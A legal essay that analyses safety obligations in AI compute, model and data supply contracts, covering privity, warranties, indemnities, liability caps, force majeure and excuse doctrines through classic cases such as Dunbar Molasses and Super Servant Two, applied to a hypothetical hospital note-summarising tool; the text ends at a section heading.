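# When a Supplier Refuses: Safety Obligations in AI Compute, Model and Data Contracts

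## Who owes what to whom when an AI product depends on suppliers

A safety obligation in a contract for an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a duty concerning the system's testing, documentation, monitoring, security or permitted use. Some of these duties come from the contract and others from legislation. The company that owes one often cannot perform it alone. Its product may use a model that another company trained and run on chips that someone else owns. The company then needs those suppliers to share test results, report faults or keep the service running. If a supplier refuses, the outcome depends first on who owed the duty, and then on contract law rules about ending an agreement, buying a substitute and excusing a party that cannot perform.

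A supplier is a company that provides chips, computing capacity, models or data to others that build on them. An integrator is a company that builds a product on a supplier's input and is responsible to a customer for the result.

### From chip to customer

The chain starts with chip designers and manufacturers such as Nvidia and TSMC. Cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure put the chips in data centres and rent out computing capacity. Model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic use that capacity to train and run their models, on data that firms such as Scale AI collect and label. Integrators pay for access to a finished model, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the model and receive answers. Customers buy the integrator's product and may know little about the suppliers behind it, since the companies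 in these chains often disclose few of their dependencies, as *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) points out.

AI suppliers and their customers form a network more than a line. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) started from 36 large model developers and used a language model to extract business relationships from over 13,000 public documents. After filtering, the dataset had 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links, counting a relationship once for each month in which a document reported it. Many companies hold several positions at once. IBM, for example, is both OpenAI's customer and a supplier to its own clients, because it rents OpenAI's models when those clients' applications need a larger one. According to another entry, ByteDance reached OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft Azure. The researchers checked 50 sampled relationships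 by hand and confirmed 45 in full, but the dataset omits private deals, and press releases seldom disclose supply terms.

A flaw in one developer's model update can reach many products built on that model, and poor communication between the companies makes this more likely, as *AI Supply Chains* (2025) warns. Legal responsibility for these failures does not pass back to the developer as easily.

### Who can sue whom

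Imagine a software company that sells American hospitals a tool for summarising patients' notes, built on an OpenAI model. An update to the model makes the summaries leave out drug allergies. A hospital can sue the software company under their contract, and the software company can sue OpenAI, subject to the terms of its own contract with OpenAI. The hospital has no contract with OpenAI.

The rule that blocks the hospital is privity of contract, which lets only a party to a contract enforce it. According to the official notes to Britain's *Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999*, the old rule applied even when the parties had made the contract for the outsider's benefit. Section 1 of the Act loosened it. An outsider whom the contract expressly identifies may now enforce a term if the contract provides for that, or if the term purports to benefit the outsider and nothing in the contract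 shows that the parties intended the outsider not to enforce it. American courts similarly let an outsider sue if the parties meant to benefit that outsider.

Both exceptions depend on what the parties intended, so a supplier can rule them out with one sentence in the contract. OpenAI's Services Agreement (May 2025), its standard contract for business customers, excludes intended third-party beneficiaries and gives outsiders no right to sue. An injured outsider may still have a claim that does not rest on contract, such as negligence. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that in Europe the revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability (liability without proof of fault) to makers of defective components and software.

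So the hospital has to recover its loss from the integrator, which may then have to bring a separate claim against the model developer. OpenAI sends disputes with its customers to private arbitration, as does Anthropic under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, as posted in November 2026. An integrator that a hospital sues in open court therefore ordinarily cannot bring the developer into the same case. It could lose to the hospital in court because the summaries were unsafe, then lose to the developer in arbitration because the developer never promised safe summaries.

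### Where a safety duty comes from

The software company in this example owes safety duties from three directions at once.

A company that uses a supplier's model to summarize patient records for a hospital can have obligations under legislation, its contract with the hospital and the supplier's terms. HIPAA, the American health privacy statute, requires companies that process patient records for hospitals to safeguard them, whatever their contracts say. The hospital's contract might also require the company to test every new version of the model before doctors use it and to report faults within three days. If the supplier is OpenAI, its Services Agreement bars customers from processing protected health information until they have signed a separate healthcare addendum, and makes the integrator responsible for everything its end users do through its application. The *Service terms* (2026)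 add that OpenAI's services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. If a doctor uses the summary tool to choose a treatment, the integrator may have complied with HIPAA and satisfied the hospital but still have a problem under OpenAI's terms.

These duties can also be impossible to reconcile. The hospital wants a test before each new version goes live. Under the Services Agreement, OpenAI may update its services periodically and promises notice only if an update materially reduces their functionality. The integrator's remedy is then to terminate the agreement on thirty days' notice, and it has five business days from OpenAI's notice to decide. An update that keeps every function but changes how the model handles allergies requires no notice under that clause. Developers often let customers stay on a fixed version of a model, which helps until the developer retires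 that version.

Legislators have a reason to put the duty on the company nearest the user, because that company knows what the product is for. But it may not know what went into the model. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that a regulated user is expected to manage risks that others built in upstream, and may be unaware of them, partly because the upstream company may not have noticed them either. The paper proposes keeping the regulated user primarily responsible while also holding developers to account according to their contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. The proposal seems right about who holds the relevant knowledge, though regulators would still contact the integrator first.

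An integrator can also take on more legal responsibility by modifying the system. Under the EU AI Act, a downstream company that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, the role that carries most of the Act's duties.

### Four kinds of refusal

A supplier's refusal can take any of four forms:

- It ends or limits supply, as when a model developer gives a software company thirty days' notice and closes its account.
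- It withholds information, access or testing, as when a data vendor will not disclose where it got the medical records in a training set.
- It rejects the terms that the other side demands, as when a cloud company strikes out a clause that would let a bank's inspectors into its data centre.
- A government forbids it to perform, as when an export order stops a chipmaker from shipping to a customer in China.

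In the last case, commercial and government decisions can be hard to separate. One of Cen and colleagues' examples is ByteDance's plan to spend about $14 billion on Nvidia chips in 2026, which depended on whether Nvidia could lawfully sell its H200 processor in China.

It also matters whether the refusal hinders safety or protects it. Suppose the model developer will not release test results that the hospital's contract requires. The integrator then cannot meet its safety duty, and its claim against the developer depends on whether the developer promised those results. Under standard terms, it usually did not. Now suppose the developer instead cuts off the integrator because it believes doctors are letting the tool write prescriptions unreviewed. The developer is then enforcing its own safety rule, and the dispute is about whether the use broke that rule. If so, the integrator has no claim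 against the developer, may owe it money, and still has a hospital customer without a product.

The wording of the supplier's rights matters a good deal in the prescription case. Anthropic may suspend a customer if it "reasonably believes" that the customer or its users are breaking the usage policy. An integrator that can prove its users did nothing wrong may still lose if Anthropic's belief was reasonable at the time. OpenAI's equivalent clause applies when the customer violates the agreement or policies, which leaves more room to argue about the facts. A supplier that can end the contract without giving a reason does not need to show that its safety concern is sound, or even that safety is its real motive.

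Information also tends to flow only from customer to supplier. Anthropic requires customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for information about who they are and how they use the service. The same section of its terms does not require Anthropic to answer an integrator's questions about how it tested the model.

### The terms that allocate the risk

The most basic promise in a supply contract is the warranty, which covers the quality or performance of what is supplied. OpenAI warrants that its services will conform in all material respects with its documentation, and otherwise provides them "as is". It defines documentation to include any documentation it makes public, so an integrator might argue that the warranty covers a published safety report. Anthropic warrants only that it has authority to enter the contract and that doing so does not break its corporate rules.

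AI vendors commonly give thin warranties. Mack, in *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, compared a sample of AI vendors' contracts with ordinary software subscriptions, using data from the contract-rating company TermScout. Only 17% of the AI contracts warranted that the product would match its documentation, compared with 42% of the software contracts, and 17% committed the vendor to comply with all applicable laws, compared with 36%. Mack does not give the sample size, so the figures are a better guide to the direction of the difference than to its size.

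A flow-down clause obliges a contractor to put its own duties into its contracts with suppliers. For example, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for American federal agencies, issued a clause on language models in September 2026 that requires contractors to pass certain data-protection requirements to subcontractors that handle government data. The contractor remains responsible even if it does not control the model, according to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). But a contractor can pass on its duties only if the supplier agrees to them. OpenAI's Services Agreement voids any terms that a customer attaches to its purchase order, so an integrator has to negotiate to include the government's requirements, and a small integrator may have no bargaining power. The law firm Fox Rothschild, writing about an earlier draft of the GSA clause, noted that a contractor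 typically answers for its subcontractors but not for independent third parties. A model developer that sells to everyone on the same standard terms looks more like a third party.

An audit right lets one side inspect the other's systems or records, or send someone to do it. OpenAI offers a weaker right, to request a copy of an independent auditor's report at most once a year. The report covers security policies and controls, so the hospital would learn little from it about missing allergies. Buyers with bargaining power are asking for more. Morgan Lewis' *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts* describes sophisticated customers pressing for audit rights and performance warranties, while vendors resist some of these demands and the balance slowly shifts.

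Other terms decide who pays. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other side's losses from a specified kind of claim, usually by an outsider. OpenAI and Anthropic both indemnify business customers against claims that the service infringes intellectual property, which only 33% of Mack's sample did. Neither promise covers a claim from a patient injured by a bad summary. OpenAI's customers must also indemnify it against outsiders' claims related to their applications, so if the injured patient sues OpenAI, the software company may have to pay OpenAI's costs. OpenAI withdraws its protection for the model's output if the customer disabled or ignored OpenAI's safety features, so a customer's safety lapse can leave it without cover for a copyright claim.

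Integrators also pass risk on to their users. Anysphere requires users of Cursor, its coding tool built on other companies' models, to indemnify it against claims over unauthorised use, legal violations or content they submit, according to *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026). *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026), a comparison of generative-AI services, found that every provider it covered made the user solely responsible for ensuring that outputs met the user's requirements. Lawyers for customers try to shift risk back to vendors, and one guide in the National Law Review recommends that a vendor's indemnity cover the acts of its subcontractors.

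A liability cap limits the damages that one side can recover. OpenAI and Anthropic both set it at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months. If the software company paid $300,000 in that year and owes the hospital $4 million because the model failed, it can recover at most $300,000 from the developer and must pay the other $3.7 million itself. Anthropic also excludes the cost of buying a substitute, known as cover, which would otherwise be a standard item of damages. Both companies exempt indemnities from the cap, whether the developer or the customer gives them. But the developers' indemnities concern intellectual property, while the customers' extend to misuse and, with OpenAI, anything related to the customer's application. Integrators therefore bear most of the uncapped safety risk.

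A suspension right lets the supplier stop service while the contract continues. OpenAI may suspend service only if the law requires it, the customer has violated the agreement or policies, or suspension is necessary to prevent or end a security emergency. Anthropic's list of grounds is longer and includes a material increase in its own costs. Anthropic may also suspend service if one of its vendors cuts off something it needs to provide that service, and it accepts no liability for the consequences. So if a cloud company refuses to serve Anthropic, an integrator on the standard terms can lose access to its model and have no claim against either company.

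Termination for cause ends a contract because the other side broke it. OpenAI and Anthropic both give the party in breach thirty days to fix the breach. Termination for convenience needs no reason. Anthropic can use it on thirty days' notice, and its customers can use it at any time. OpenAI's agreement of May 2025 contains no general right of this kind, so a customer with a fixed term has somewhat more secure supply. Neither arrangement helps much if the hospital's contract runs for three years.

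A force majeure clause excuses or suspends performance when events outside a party's control prevent it. OpenAI's covers governmental action, terrorism, earthquakes, labour conditions and power failures, but does not excuse payment. The clause is still in the version dated January 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Force majeure exclusion for payment obligations* (2026). ConductAtlas archives companies' terms and found similar clauses on 281 of 343 platforms. Without such a clause, a party has to rely on the excuses the law provides, which are frustration in England and impracticability in the United States. An integrator is exposed if its supplier's contract excuses the supplier for a government order but its own contract with the hospital contains no equivalent excuse.

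### Goods, services or a licence

The default rules that fill gaps in a contract depend on whether it covers goods or services. In the United States, sales of goods (roughly, movable things) fall under Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that every state except Louisiana has adopted for sales. Article 2 gives a buyer an implied warranty that goods from a regular dealer are fit for their ordinary purpose, a right to demand assurance if the seller's performance looks doubtful, and a right to buy elsewhere and claim the difference in price. It also sets out when a seller escapes liability because supply has become impracticable, and how that seller must divide what it still has. Services fall under judge-made contract law, which varies between states and implies fewer promises about the result.

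Nvidia chips are plainly goods, but access to a model over an API is hard to describe that way. OpenAI grants "only a limited right to use the Services" and transfers no ownership. Morgan Lewis reports that AI deals mostly follow the pattern of software subscriptions, in which the customer pays for access to a platform the vendor maintains. Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code applies to such a contract at most by analogy. A court may borrow one of its rules because the rule seems sensible, but the other side can object that the code does not apply.

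Software that the customer installs falls between goods and services. In *Advent Systems v Unisys* (1991), a federal appeals court treated software as goods, reasoning that a program fixed in a physical medium can be moved and sold like a recording of music. When a contract mixes goods and services, courts commonly ask which predominates. An AI contract can contain several of these elements. OpenAI's service terms grant a licence to install downloaded code on the customer's own machines, treat that code as part of the services, and require the customer to delete it when the contract ends. For federal agencies, its Services Agreement classifies the services as commercial computer software, but that category comes from procurement rules and does not settle whether Article 2 applies.

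Both developers disclaim the implied warranties, so classification is unlikely to give an integrator a safety promise that isn't in the contract. Classification matters more after a supplier refuses. A company whose chips never arrive can invoke a statute with detailed rules on substitutes and shortages, while a company that loses access to a model must rely on its contract and any rules a judge is willing to apply by analogy.

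## Is a seller excused when its own source fails? The molasses and barge cases

Liability for breach of contract does not usually depend on fault. A company that fails to deliver what it promised owes damages, even if it tried hard and someone else caused the failure. Courts allow a few narrow excuses, which they developed mostly in disputes about commodities, ships and buildings. An integrator whose model supplier withdraws would have to qualify for one of these excuses to avoid liability.

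### The molasses case

In December 1927 the Dunbar Molasses Company, a middleman, agreed to sell Canadian Industrial Alcohol about 1.5 million gallons of refined blackstrap, a grade of molasses, from the National Sugar Refinery at Yonkers, New York. Shipments were to begin after 1 April 1928. Dunbar had no contract with the refinery. While the sale contract was in force, the refinery produced 485,848 gallons, much less than its capacity, and allotted 344,083 to Dunbar. Dunbar shipped its whole allotment, but the buyer had ordered more than four times as much and sued.

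Dunbar argued that the contract implicitly required it to deliver only as much as the refinery was willing to supply. Benjamin Cardozo (1932) rejected this argument for a unanimous New York Court of Appeals in *Canadian Industrial Alcohol Co. v. Dunbar Molasses Co.* He asked whether the parties had made the bargain on the unstated assumption that certain circumstances would continue. He was willing to assume that Dunbar's duty would have ended if the refinery had been destroyed, or if war or a failed sugar crop had cut its output. An unavoidable strike might conceivably have been enough. But the refinery had simply made less molasses, and he did not think a buyer would expect its contract to lapse whenever a refiner chose to do that.

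Dunbar could also have protected itself. Nothing in the record suggested that it could not have made a timely contract with the refinery, and it did not show that it had tried to do so in the months before shipments began. Dunbar had not told the buyer that it lacked such a contract. Cardozo thought that if it had, the buyer would very likely have gone straight to the refinery.

He indicated that the court might have excused Dunbar if the buyer had bargained for molasses supplied under a particular contract between Dunbar and the refiner, and the refiner had then broken that contract through no fault of Dunbar's. A middleman can therefore make its supplier's promise part of the deal with its customer, but it has to obtain that promise first.

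Dunbar also pointed to substitutes it had offered, including 400,000 gallons from another refinery at 6½ cents a gallon, but the court held that the buyer had no duty to accept them. In October 1928 the buyer announced that it would buy on the open market and charge Dunbar the difference. The market price was then about 7¾ cents, so replacing the missing 1.16 million gallons would have cost roughly $35,000 more than the contract price, on an order worth about $71,000.

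### Impracticability in American law

The Uniform Commercial Code has a similar rule for sales of goods. Under Section 2-615, printed in the New York State Senate's *Excuse by Failure of Presupposed Conditions*, the seller must show that an event made performance as agreed impracticable, and that both sides had contracted on the basic assumption that the event would not occur. The seller must not have taken on a greater obligation, and it must notify its buyers and divide whatever it still has among them.

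For services, courts often look to section 261 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of American contract law by lawyers and judges at the American Law Institute. Its test is nearly identical, but it expressly requires that the event occurred without the fault of the party claiming the excuse. An integrator selling access to a hosted tool would probably rely on section 261, because that access is a service.

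The law professor Steven Walt calls the doctrine easy to state and difficult to apply, because the Code defines neither "basic assumption" nor "impracticable". Courts get more help from the drafters' official comments, which appear with the D.C. Council's *§ 28:2-615*. Under comment 4, a higher cost alone does not excuse a seller, and neither does a rise or collapse in the market. A severe shortage can excuse a seller if it results from something like a war, an embargo or the unforeseen shutdown of a major source.

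Under Comment 5, a seller can be excused when its source fails "through casualty" if the agreement made that source exclusive or the circumstances show that both parties assumed the seller would use it. The seller must also have taken "all due measures to assure himself that his source will not fail", for which the comment cites Dunbar. It must then hand over to the buyer its rights against the defaulting source, to the extent of the buyer's contract.

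Sellers often fail to prove that a source was exclusive. In the North Carolina Court of Appeals' *Alamance County Board of Education v. Bobby Murray Chevrolet, Inc.* (1996), a dealer could not deliver promised vehicles because General Motors did not supply them. The court found no evidence that the buyers knew General Motors was the dealer's only source, and held that the dealer had assumed the risk. The *Sales and Leases Outline*, a study guide, describes a coal distributor whose contract named one mine as the "primary source". The distributor probably had no excuse when the mine shut, because "primary" does not mean "sole" and the distributor had already supplied coal from at least eight other sources.

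Foreseeability matters because, under comment 8, a seller cannot rely on a contingency if, when the parties contracted, it was "sufficiently foreshadowed" to count as an ordinary business risk of the deal.

### Frustration in English law

English judges disagreed for decades about why changed circumstances should end a contract. The modern test comes from *Davis Contractors v Fareham* (1956). A builder had agreed to put up 78 houses for a local council in eight months but took 22, largely because it could not find enough labour. It claimed that the delay had frustrated the contract, so that it could charge more than the agreed price. The House of Lords rejected the claim. Lord Radcliffe said that frustration occurs when, without either party's default, performance would be radically different from what the contract required. *A frustrating accident?*, in The In-House Lawyer, reports that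 Lord Reid asked whether the contract was wide enough to apply to the new circumstances. It also describes *The Sea Angel* (2007), in which Lord Justice Rix preferred to weigh several factors, including the contract's context and the parties' knowledge and reasonable expectations. In England, foreseeability is one of those factors.

A frustration claim can fail even after an enormous event if a party's exit was foreseeable. In *Canary Wharf v. EMA* (Smith, 2019), the European Medicines Agency, an EU body with a 25-year lease in London, told its landlord that it would treat Brexit as frustrating the lease. Smith, a High Court judge, examined whether Brexit had been foreseeable in 2011, how far the building was bespoke, and why the lease had no clause allowing the tenant to leave early. He held that the lease would continue. HSF Kramer's *Brexit isn't frustrating* (2019) explains that the parties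 had carefully negotiated terms for passing the lease to someone else, which indicated that they had contemplated the agency leaving. Shoosmiths' *Brexit does not frustrate a lease* (2019) reports that the remaining rent may have been around £500 million, and that the agency later settled and was to sublet to WeWork.

The closest English case to a model supplier's withdrawal is *CTI Group Inc. v Transclear S.A.* (Moore-Bick, 2008), which concerned a sale of 27,000 tonnes of Indonesian cement for loading at Padang. The seller, Transclear, had arranged for local suppliers to provide it. They refused after pressure from the Mexican cement company Cemex, which had learned that the buyer meant to sell the cement in Mexico (vLex, *Court Of Appeal Restates That Frustration Will Be A Rare Event*, 2008). Transclear looked for other suppliers in Indonesia and Taiwan and found none. The arbitrators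 sided with Transclear, but the High Court and the Court of Appeal held it liable.

The Court of Appeal considered that delivery had remained physically and legally possible and that the suppliers had chosen "for whatever reason" not to provide the goods, according to Inner Temple Library's *CTI Group Inc v Transclear SA* (2008). A seller that promises goods without qualification takes the risk that its suppliers will change their minds. Transclear could have made its promise conditional on supply, though the ruling may seem harsh on a seller that looked for alternatives.

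### The barge case and self-induced frustration

In July 1980 the carrier Wijsmuller agreed to move a drilling rig, the *Dan King*, from a Japanese shipyard to the North Sea. The contract allowed the carrier to use either *Super Servant One* or *Super Servant Two*, barges that partly submerged to load heavy cargo. Wijsmuller planned to use *Super Servant Two*, which sank in the Zaire River in January 1981 while unloading a different rig. It had already committed *Super Servant One* to two other contracts for the period. In February it told the rig's owners, Lauritzen, that neither vessel would come. The parties then arranged for a barge and tug to carry the rig, and each sued over its extra costs.

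In *J. Lauritzen A.S. v. Wijsmüller B.V.* (Bingham, 1990), the Court of Appeal held that the sinking did not frustrate the contract, whether or not Wijsmuller's negligence had caused it. According to Casemine's *Lauritzen A/A v. Wijsmuller BV*, the court reasoned that Wijsmuller could still have performed with its other vessel, and that its choice not to use that vessel broke the chain of causation between the sinking and the failure to perform. The court applied the rule on self-induced frustration from *Maritime National Fish v Ocean Trawlers* (1935), under which a party cannot rely on an event if its own act, fault or choice actually prevented performance.

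The result seems hard on Wijsmuller, because one barge could not do the work of two, and whichever customer it disappointed could say that it had chosen to do so. But the court's rule fits the way frustration works. Frustration ends a contract automatically, as soon as the event happens, so it can't depend on one party later deciding which customers to serve. There is also a commercial argument for the result, since Wijsmuller alone decided how many contracts to take on with two vessels.

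### International sales and the UN convention

Sales of goods between businesses in different countries often fall under the UN Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods (CISG). The United States, China and Germany have joined it, but the United Kingdom has not. Under Article 79(1), as Lexmea reproduces it, a party is not liable for a failure to perform if it proves that an impediment beyond its control caused the failure, and that it could not reasonably have taken the impediment into account when it made the contract, or avoided or overcome it afterwards.

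Article 79(2) sets a stricter test when the seller fails because a third person it engaged to perform all or part of the contract has failed. Both the seller and the third person must then satisfy Article 79(1). The convention does not define "third person", and courts and tribunals have disagreed about whether an ordinary upstream supplier counts. Garro (2007) wrote *CISG Advisory Council Opinion No 7* for a private group of scholars that promotes uniform interpretation of the convention. He reports that some tribunals applied Article 79(1) to suppliers, others applied Article 79(2), and a few did not specify. He argues that Article 79(1) governs suppliers of raw materials or parts, because they only make the seller's own performance possible. In his view, the stricter test is for an independent company to which the seller hands over part of the job, such as delivering to the buyer.

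Even so, a seller can't easily blame its supplier, because sellers generally carry the risk of obtaining what they sell. In 1994 an Austrian vine nursery bought 5,000 kilograms of wax from a German dealer for about 27,000 marks. The wax, which came directly from its manufacturer, damaged the vines, and the nursery claimed more than 14 million Austrian schillings, roughly two million marks. The dealer said that it was only an intermediary and had never handled the wax. Germany's Federal Court of Justice (1999) held it responsible anyway, since it makes no difference to a buyer whether the seller makes the goods or gets them from someone else. The court sent the case back to decide whether the nursery had increased its own losses, partly by allegedly continuing to use the wax after learning of the defect.

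Tribunals have made exceptions. In 1995 a Russian arbitration tribunal excused a seller after an emergency halted its supplier's production, and in 1998 a French court excused one that had sold a supplier's defective goods in good faith. Garro would also allow the excuse where the supplier is the only available source or the buyer chose that supplier. Even then, the excuse lasts only as long as the impediment and protects the seller only from liability for damages. The buyer may still be able to reduce the price or, in serious cases, end the contract.

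### Dividing a short supply

Sometimes a supplier cuts an integrator's capacity without ending it. In the United States, if a cause that qualifies as an excuse affects only part of a seller's capacity, the seller must allocate what is left among its customers in a fair and reasonable way. The Maine Legislature's *Excuse by failure of presupposed conditions* sets out this duty in that state's version of section 2-615. Under section 2-616, a buyer that receives notice of an allocation may agree in writing to take its share, or may end the affected part of the contract. If it does neither within a reasonable time of no more than thirty days, that part lapses.

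Comment 11 to section 2-615 allows the seller, when allocating supplies, to include regular customers that have no contract and its own manufacturing needs. By analogy, a cloud company that loses half its chips to a qualifying event might claim some of the remaining capacity for its own models. When prices have risen, the seller must take particular care, and in case of doubt it should favour its contract customers and divide supplies evenly among them regardless of what each one pays.

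A seller without an excuse gets no help from these rules, however fairly it divides the goods. English law has no general equivalent. After the first ruling in the barge case, the maritime law journal article *Self-Induced Frustration and Force Majeure Clauses* warned that a seller with too little for everyone would probably be in breach of its contracts with the buyers it left short, unless those contracts contained a suitable clause.

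### If an integrator's only model supplier withdraws

Suppose the software company that sells hospitals a tool for summarising patients' notes has promised one hospital three years of service. In the second year, its only model supplier stops supplying it on thirty days' notice. The hospital's contract does not name the model, and a rival developer sells one that could do the job.

The software company would almost certainly be liable. It promised summaries, which it could still produce with another model. Under comment 4, the seller bears extra costs of this kind, and in *Davis* the English courts gave the builder no relief when the job took much longer than planned. If the CISG applied to a hosted service at all, the company could have overcome the impediment by switching models. Garro accepts that extreme hardship might count under Article 79, but as of 2007 he knew of no court that had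 excused a party on that ground.

The hospital's contract also requires a test of every new version of the model before doctors use it. If the test takes ten weeks and the notice period is thirty days, the company will either stop the service for some weeks or run an untested model on patients' records. Either would probably be a breach, though damages for an interruption are likely to be much smaller than damages for an injured patient.

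The thirty-day notice period weakens the company's case, because the company knew when it signed with the hospital that its supplier could leave in a month. Any customer on Anthropic's standard terms is in the same position. Under comment 8 that risk was foreshadowed, and under Article 79 the company could have taken it into account. The company might answer that it did everything it could, since no developer would have given a small customer a three-year commitment. A court could find that persuasive if the company, unlike Dunbar, had asked for such a commitment and had warned the hospital that it was refused.

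If the contract names the model as the only one the software company may use, an American court has more reason to excuse the company, because Comment 5 treats an exclusive source as a basic assumption of the contract. But a developer's decision to leave a market is not obviously a casualty under the comment, and Dunbar lost because of its refinery's business decision. The second half of the comment is broader and covers an agreed source that fails "for causes beyond the seller's control". I think this is the software company's best argument, but I am not confident it would win.

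In England, naming the model in the contract would help the software company less. Transclear's contract specified Indonesian cement, but Transclear still lost because its suppliers had chosen not to sell. A term that allows the software company to substitute an equivalent model would help the hospital, much as the right to pass on the lease helped the landlord in *Canary Wharf*.

A seller is probably excused only if it had no alternative source, and even that may not be enough. According to ICLR's *CTI Group Inc v Transclear SA*, the cement seller had no other source in the Far East, yet it was not excused. Under the CISG, the software company could have a stronger case if the developer was the only possible source, or if the hospital had insisted on that developer. But the hospital might reply that a developer that processes every patient's note on its own servers is performing part of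 the contract, which would bring in the stricter test of Article 79(2).

Whether the software company is excused also depends on why the developer withdrew. If the developer left because the software company broke the developer's usage policy, the software company caused the withdrawal and these excuses are unlikely to apply. If the developer broke a binding promise to supply, Cardozo's exception may apply, provided that the hospital's contract depended on that promise. Under comment 5, the software company would then have to turn over its claim against the developer to the hospital, and the developer's liability cap would limit the value of that claim. With the figures used earlier, the hospital would exchange a $4 million claim for one worth at most $300,000.

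If the developer continues to supply the model but won't share the test results that the hospital's contract requires, the software company can still provide summaries, so a court may see the missing results as secondary to the main performance. Comment 7 does not allow a complete excuse in that situation, although good faith may justify some delay while the parties try to renegotiate. None of these doctrines affects statutory duties, so HIPAA still applies to any patient records the company keeps after its contract with the hospital ends.

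### Clauses that cover a supplier's failure

A force majeure clause can change most of these answers, as it did in the barge case. Clause 17 of Wijsmuller's contract allowed it to cancel for force majeure, perils of the sea, strikes, blockades, harbour congestion and similar events. The trial judge held that Wijsmuller could use the clause if its negligence had not caused the sinking, and Lauritzen did not appeal that point. So although the sinking could not frustrate the contract, it could still entitle Wijsmuller to cancel it. *The Construction of Force Majeure Clauses and Self-Induced Frustration*, another article in the same journal, uses the case to show the practical value of a suitable clause.

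Bingham would not let Wijsmuller cancel if its own negligence had sunk the barge. The words "perils of the sea" in clause 17 were wide enough to include a negligent sinking, but nearly everything else the clause listed was beyond Wijsmuller's control. Another clause protected Wijsmuller against loss "howsoever caused", words that clause 17 did not use. Bingham also found it unlikely that Lauritzen had agreed to let a careless carrier cancel without paying, when Lauritzen itself would have owed 40 per cent of the price for cancelling.

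A clause covering "events beyond its reasonable control" would be a weak defence for the software company. The hospital would argue that a supplier's commercial decision is unlike a war or an earthquake, and that the company could have arranged a second supplier. A better clause would expressly apply when a model developer ends, suspends or restricts access, whether or not the developer was entitled to do so. It would also need to cover a partial loss of capacity and explain how the company may divide what remains. Courts would probably still refuse to apply it if the company's own breach caused the withdrawal. Many clauses also require reasonable efforts to overcome the event, and *RTI v MUR Shipping* (2024) concerned whether that includes accepting a substitute the contract does not provide for.

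Model developers already protect themselves this way. Anthropic, for example, has the right to suspend service when a vendor cuts it off. The software company needs a matching term in its contract with the hospital.

The hospital has good reason to resist a clause that suspends "performance" when a supplier fails, because the clause could suspend the duty to test the model while doctors continue to use it. The hospital could accept the clause on condition that the tool goes offline whenever the company can't carry out the required tests, and that the hospital pays nothing during that time and may end the contract if the interruption lasts longer than, say, sixty days. It could also approve and test a second model in advance, so the company would have much less need for an excuse.

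## Ending the contract or finding a substitute: RTI v MUR Shipping and the rules on breach

When a supplier refuses to meet a safety term, the integrator can end the contract, or keep it going and claim damages. Ending it is riskier, because if a court later finds that the breach was too minor to justify leaving, the integrator has itself broken the contract and owes the supplier damages.

### How serious the breach must be

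The leading English authority is the Court of Appeal's decision in *Hong Kong Fir Shipping Co Ltd v Kawasaki Kisen Kaisha Ltd* (1961). Kawasaki hired a 25-year-old cargo ship for two years, and the owners promised that it would be "in every way fitted for ordinary cargo service". Its engines were old and needed a careful crew, but the chief engineer drank and neglected his duties. He had five engineers, while the previous owners had employed seven. The ship left Liverpool in February 1957, reached Osaka in late May after repeated delays, and stayed there for repairs until mid-September. E-Law Resources' *Hong Kong Fir Shipping v Kawasaki Kisen Kaisha* gives the time out of service as five weeks and then another fifteen.

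Kawasaki cancelled in June. By then hire rates had fallen steeply, so it could have found another ship for less. The court agreed that the owners had broken the contract but held that Kawasaki had no right to end it, since about seventeen months of the hire remained after the repairs. Kawasaki had to pay the owners £184,743.

English lawyers call a term a condition if any breach of it lets the other side end the contract. They call it a warranty if a breach only entitles the other side to damages, a narrower sense of the word than the promise about quality described earlier. Lord Justice Diplock pointed out that many promises fit neither category. A shipowner breaks the promise of seaworthiness whether the ship is missing a single nail or has a hull beyond repair. For an intermediate term like this, the innocent party may end the contract only if the breach deprives it of "substantially the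 whole benefit" that the contract was meant to give it.

Most safety promises in AI contracts are probably intermediate terms. Suppose the model developer behind the hospital summary tool has agreed to give the software company the safety test results for each new version. A report that arrives a week late is a minor breach, like the missing nail. A year without any results on medical use is much worse, but the developer could still argue that the model kept producing summaries. To end the contract, the software company would have to show that the summaries were of little use to it without the results, perhaps because its hospital contracts forbade it to run an untested version.

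A flat refusal is more serious than a delay. Lord Justice Sellers wrote that if Kawasaki had discovered the crew's incompetence at Liverpool and the owners had refused to fix it in the time allowed, "their conduct and not the unseaworthiness would have amounted to a repudiation". A repudiation is a refusal to be bound by the contract, and it allows the other side to end the contract. But a developer that withholds one report while honouring the rest of the contract has not clearly repudiated it.

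Kawasaki also argued that it should be free to leave after a reasonable wait, but the judges held that the delay had to be long enough to defeat the contract's commercial purpose. A buyer that cannot use a product safely may find that standard too generous to the seller, and can avoid it only by agreeing a deadline in the contract.

American courts ask whether a breach was material. In New York, a breach is material if it defeats the parties' object in making the contract, according to Justia's *Qualcomm Incorporated v. Texas Instruments*, a dispute over a confidentiality term. Courts commonly judge materiality by five factors from the Restatement, reproduced in a New Jersey Courts model jury instruction. The factors are how much of the expected benefit the injured party loses, whether money can make up for that loss, how much the breaching party would forfeit, how likely that party is to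 cure the failure, and whether it acted in good faith.

The software company has a fair case on these factors. Money would not adequately compensate it for not knowing whether a model drops allergies from a summary, and a developer that has refused outright is unlikely to cure the failure. The developer would emphasise the first factor, since the company still has a working model. The result is hard to predict because the five factors have no fixed weights, and the software company has to make its own decision before a court rules.

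The Uniform Commercial Code is stricter with sellers of goods. If a seller delivers chips in a single shipment, the buyer may generally reject them for any failure to match the contract, although the seller may have a chance to replace them. If the contract provides for several deliveries, the buyer must show that a defect substantially impairs the value of a delivery to reject it, or the value of the whole contract to end it.

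### Making the safety term essential

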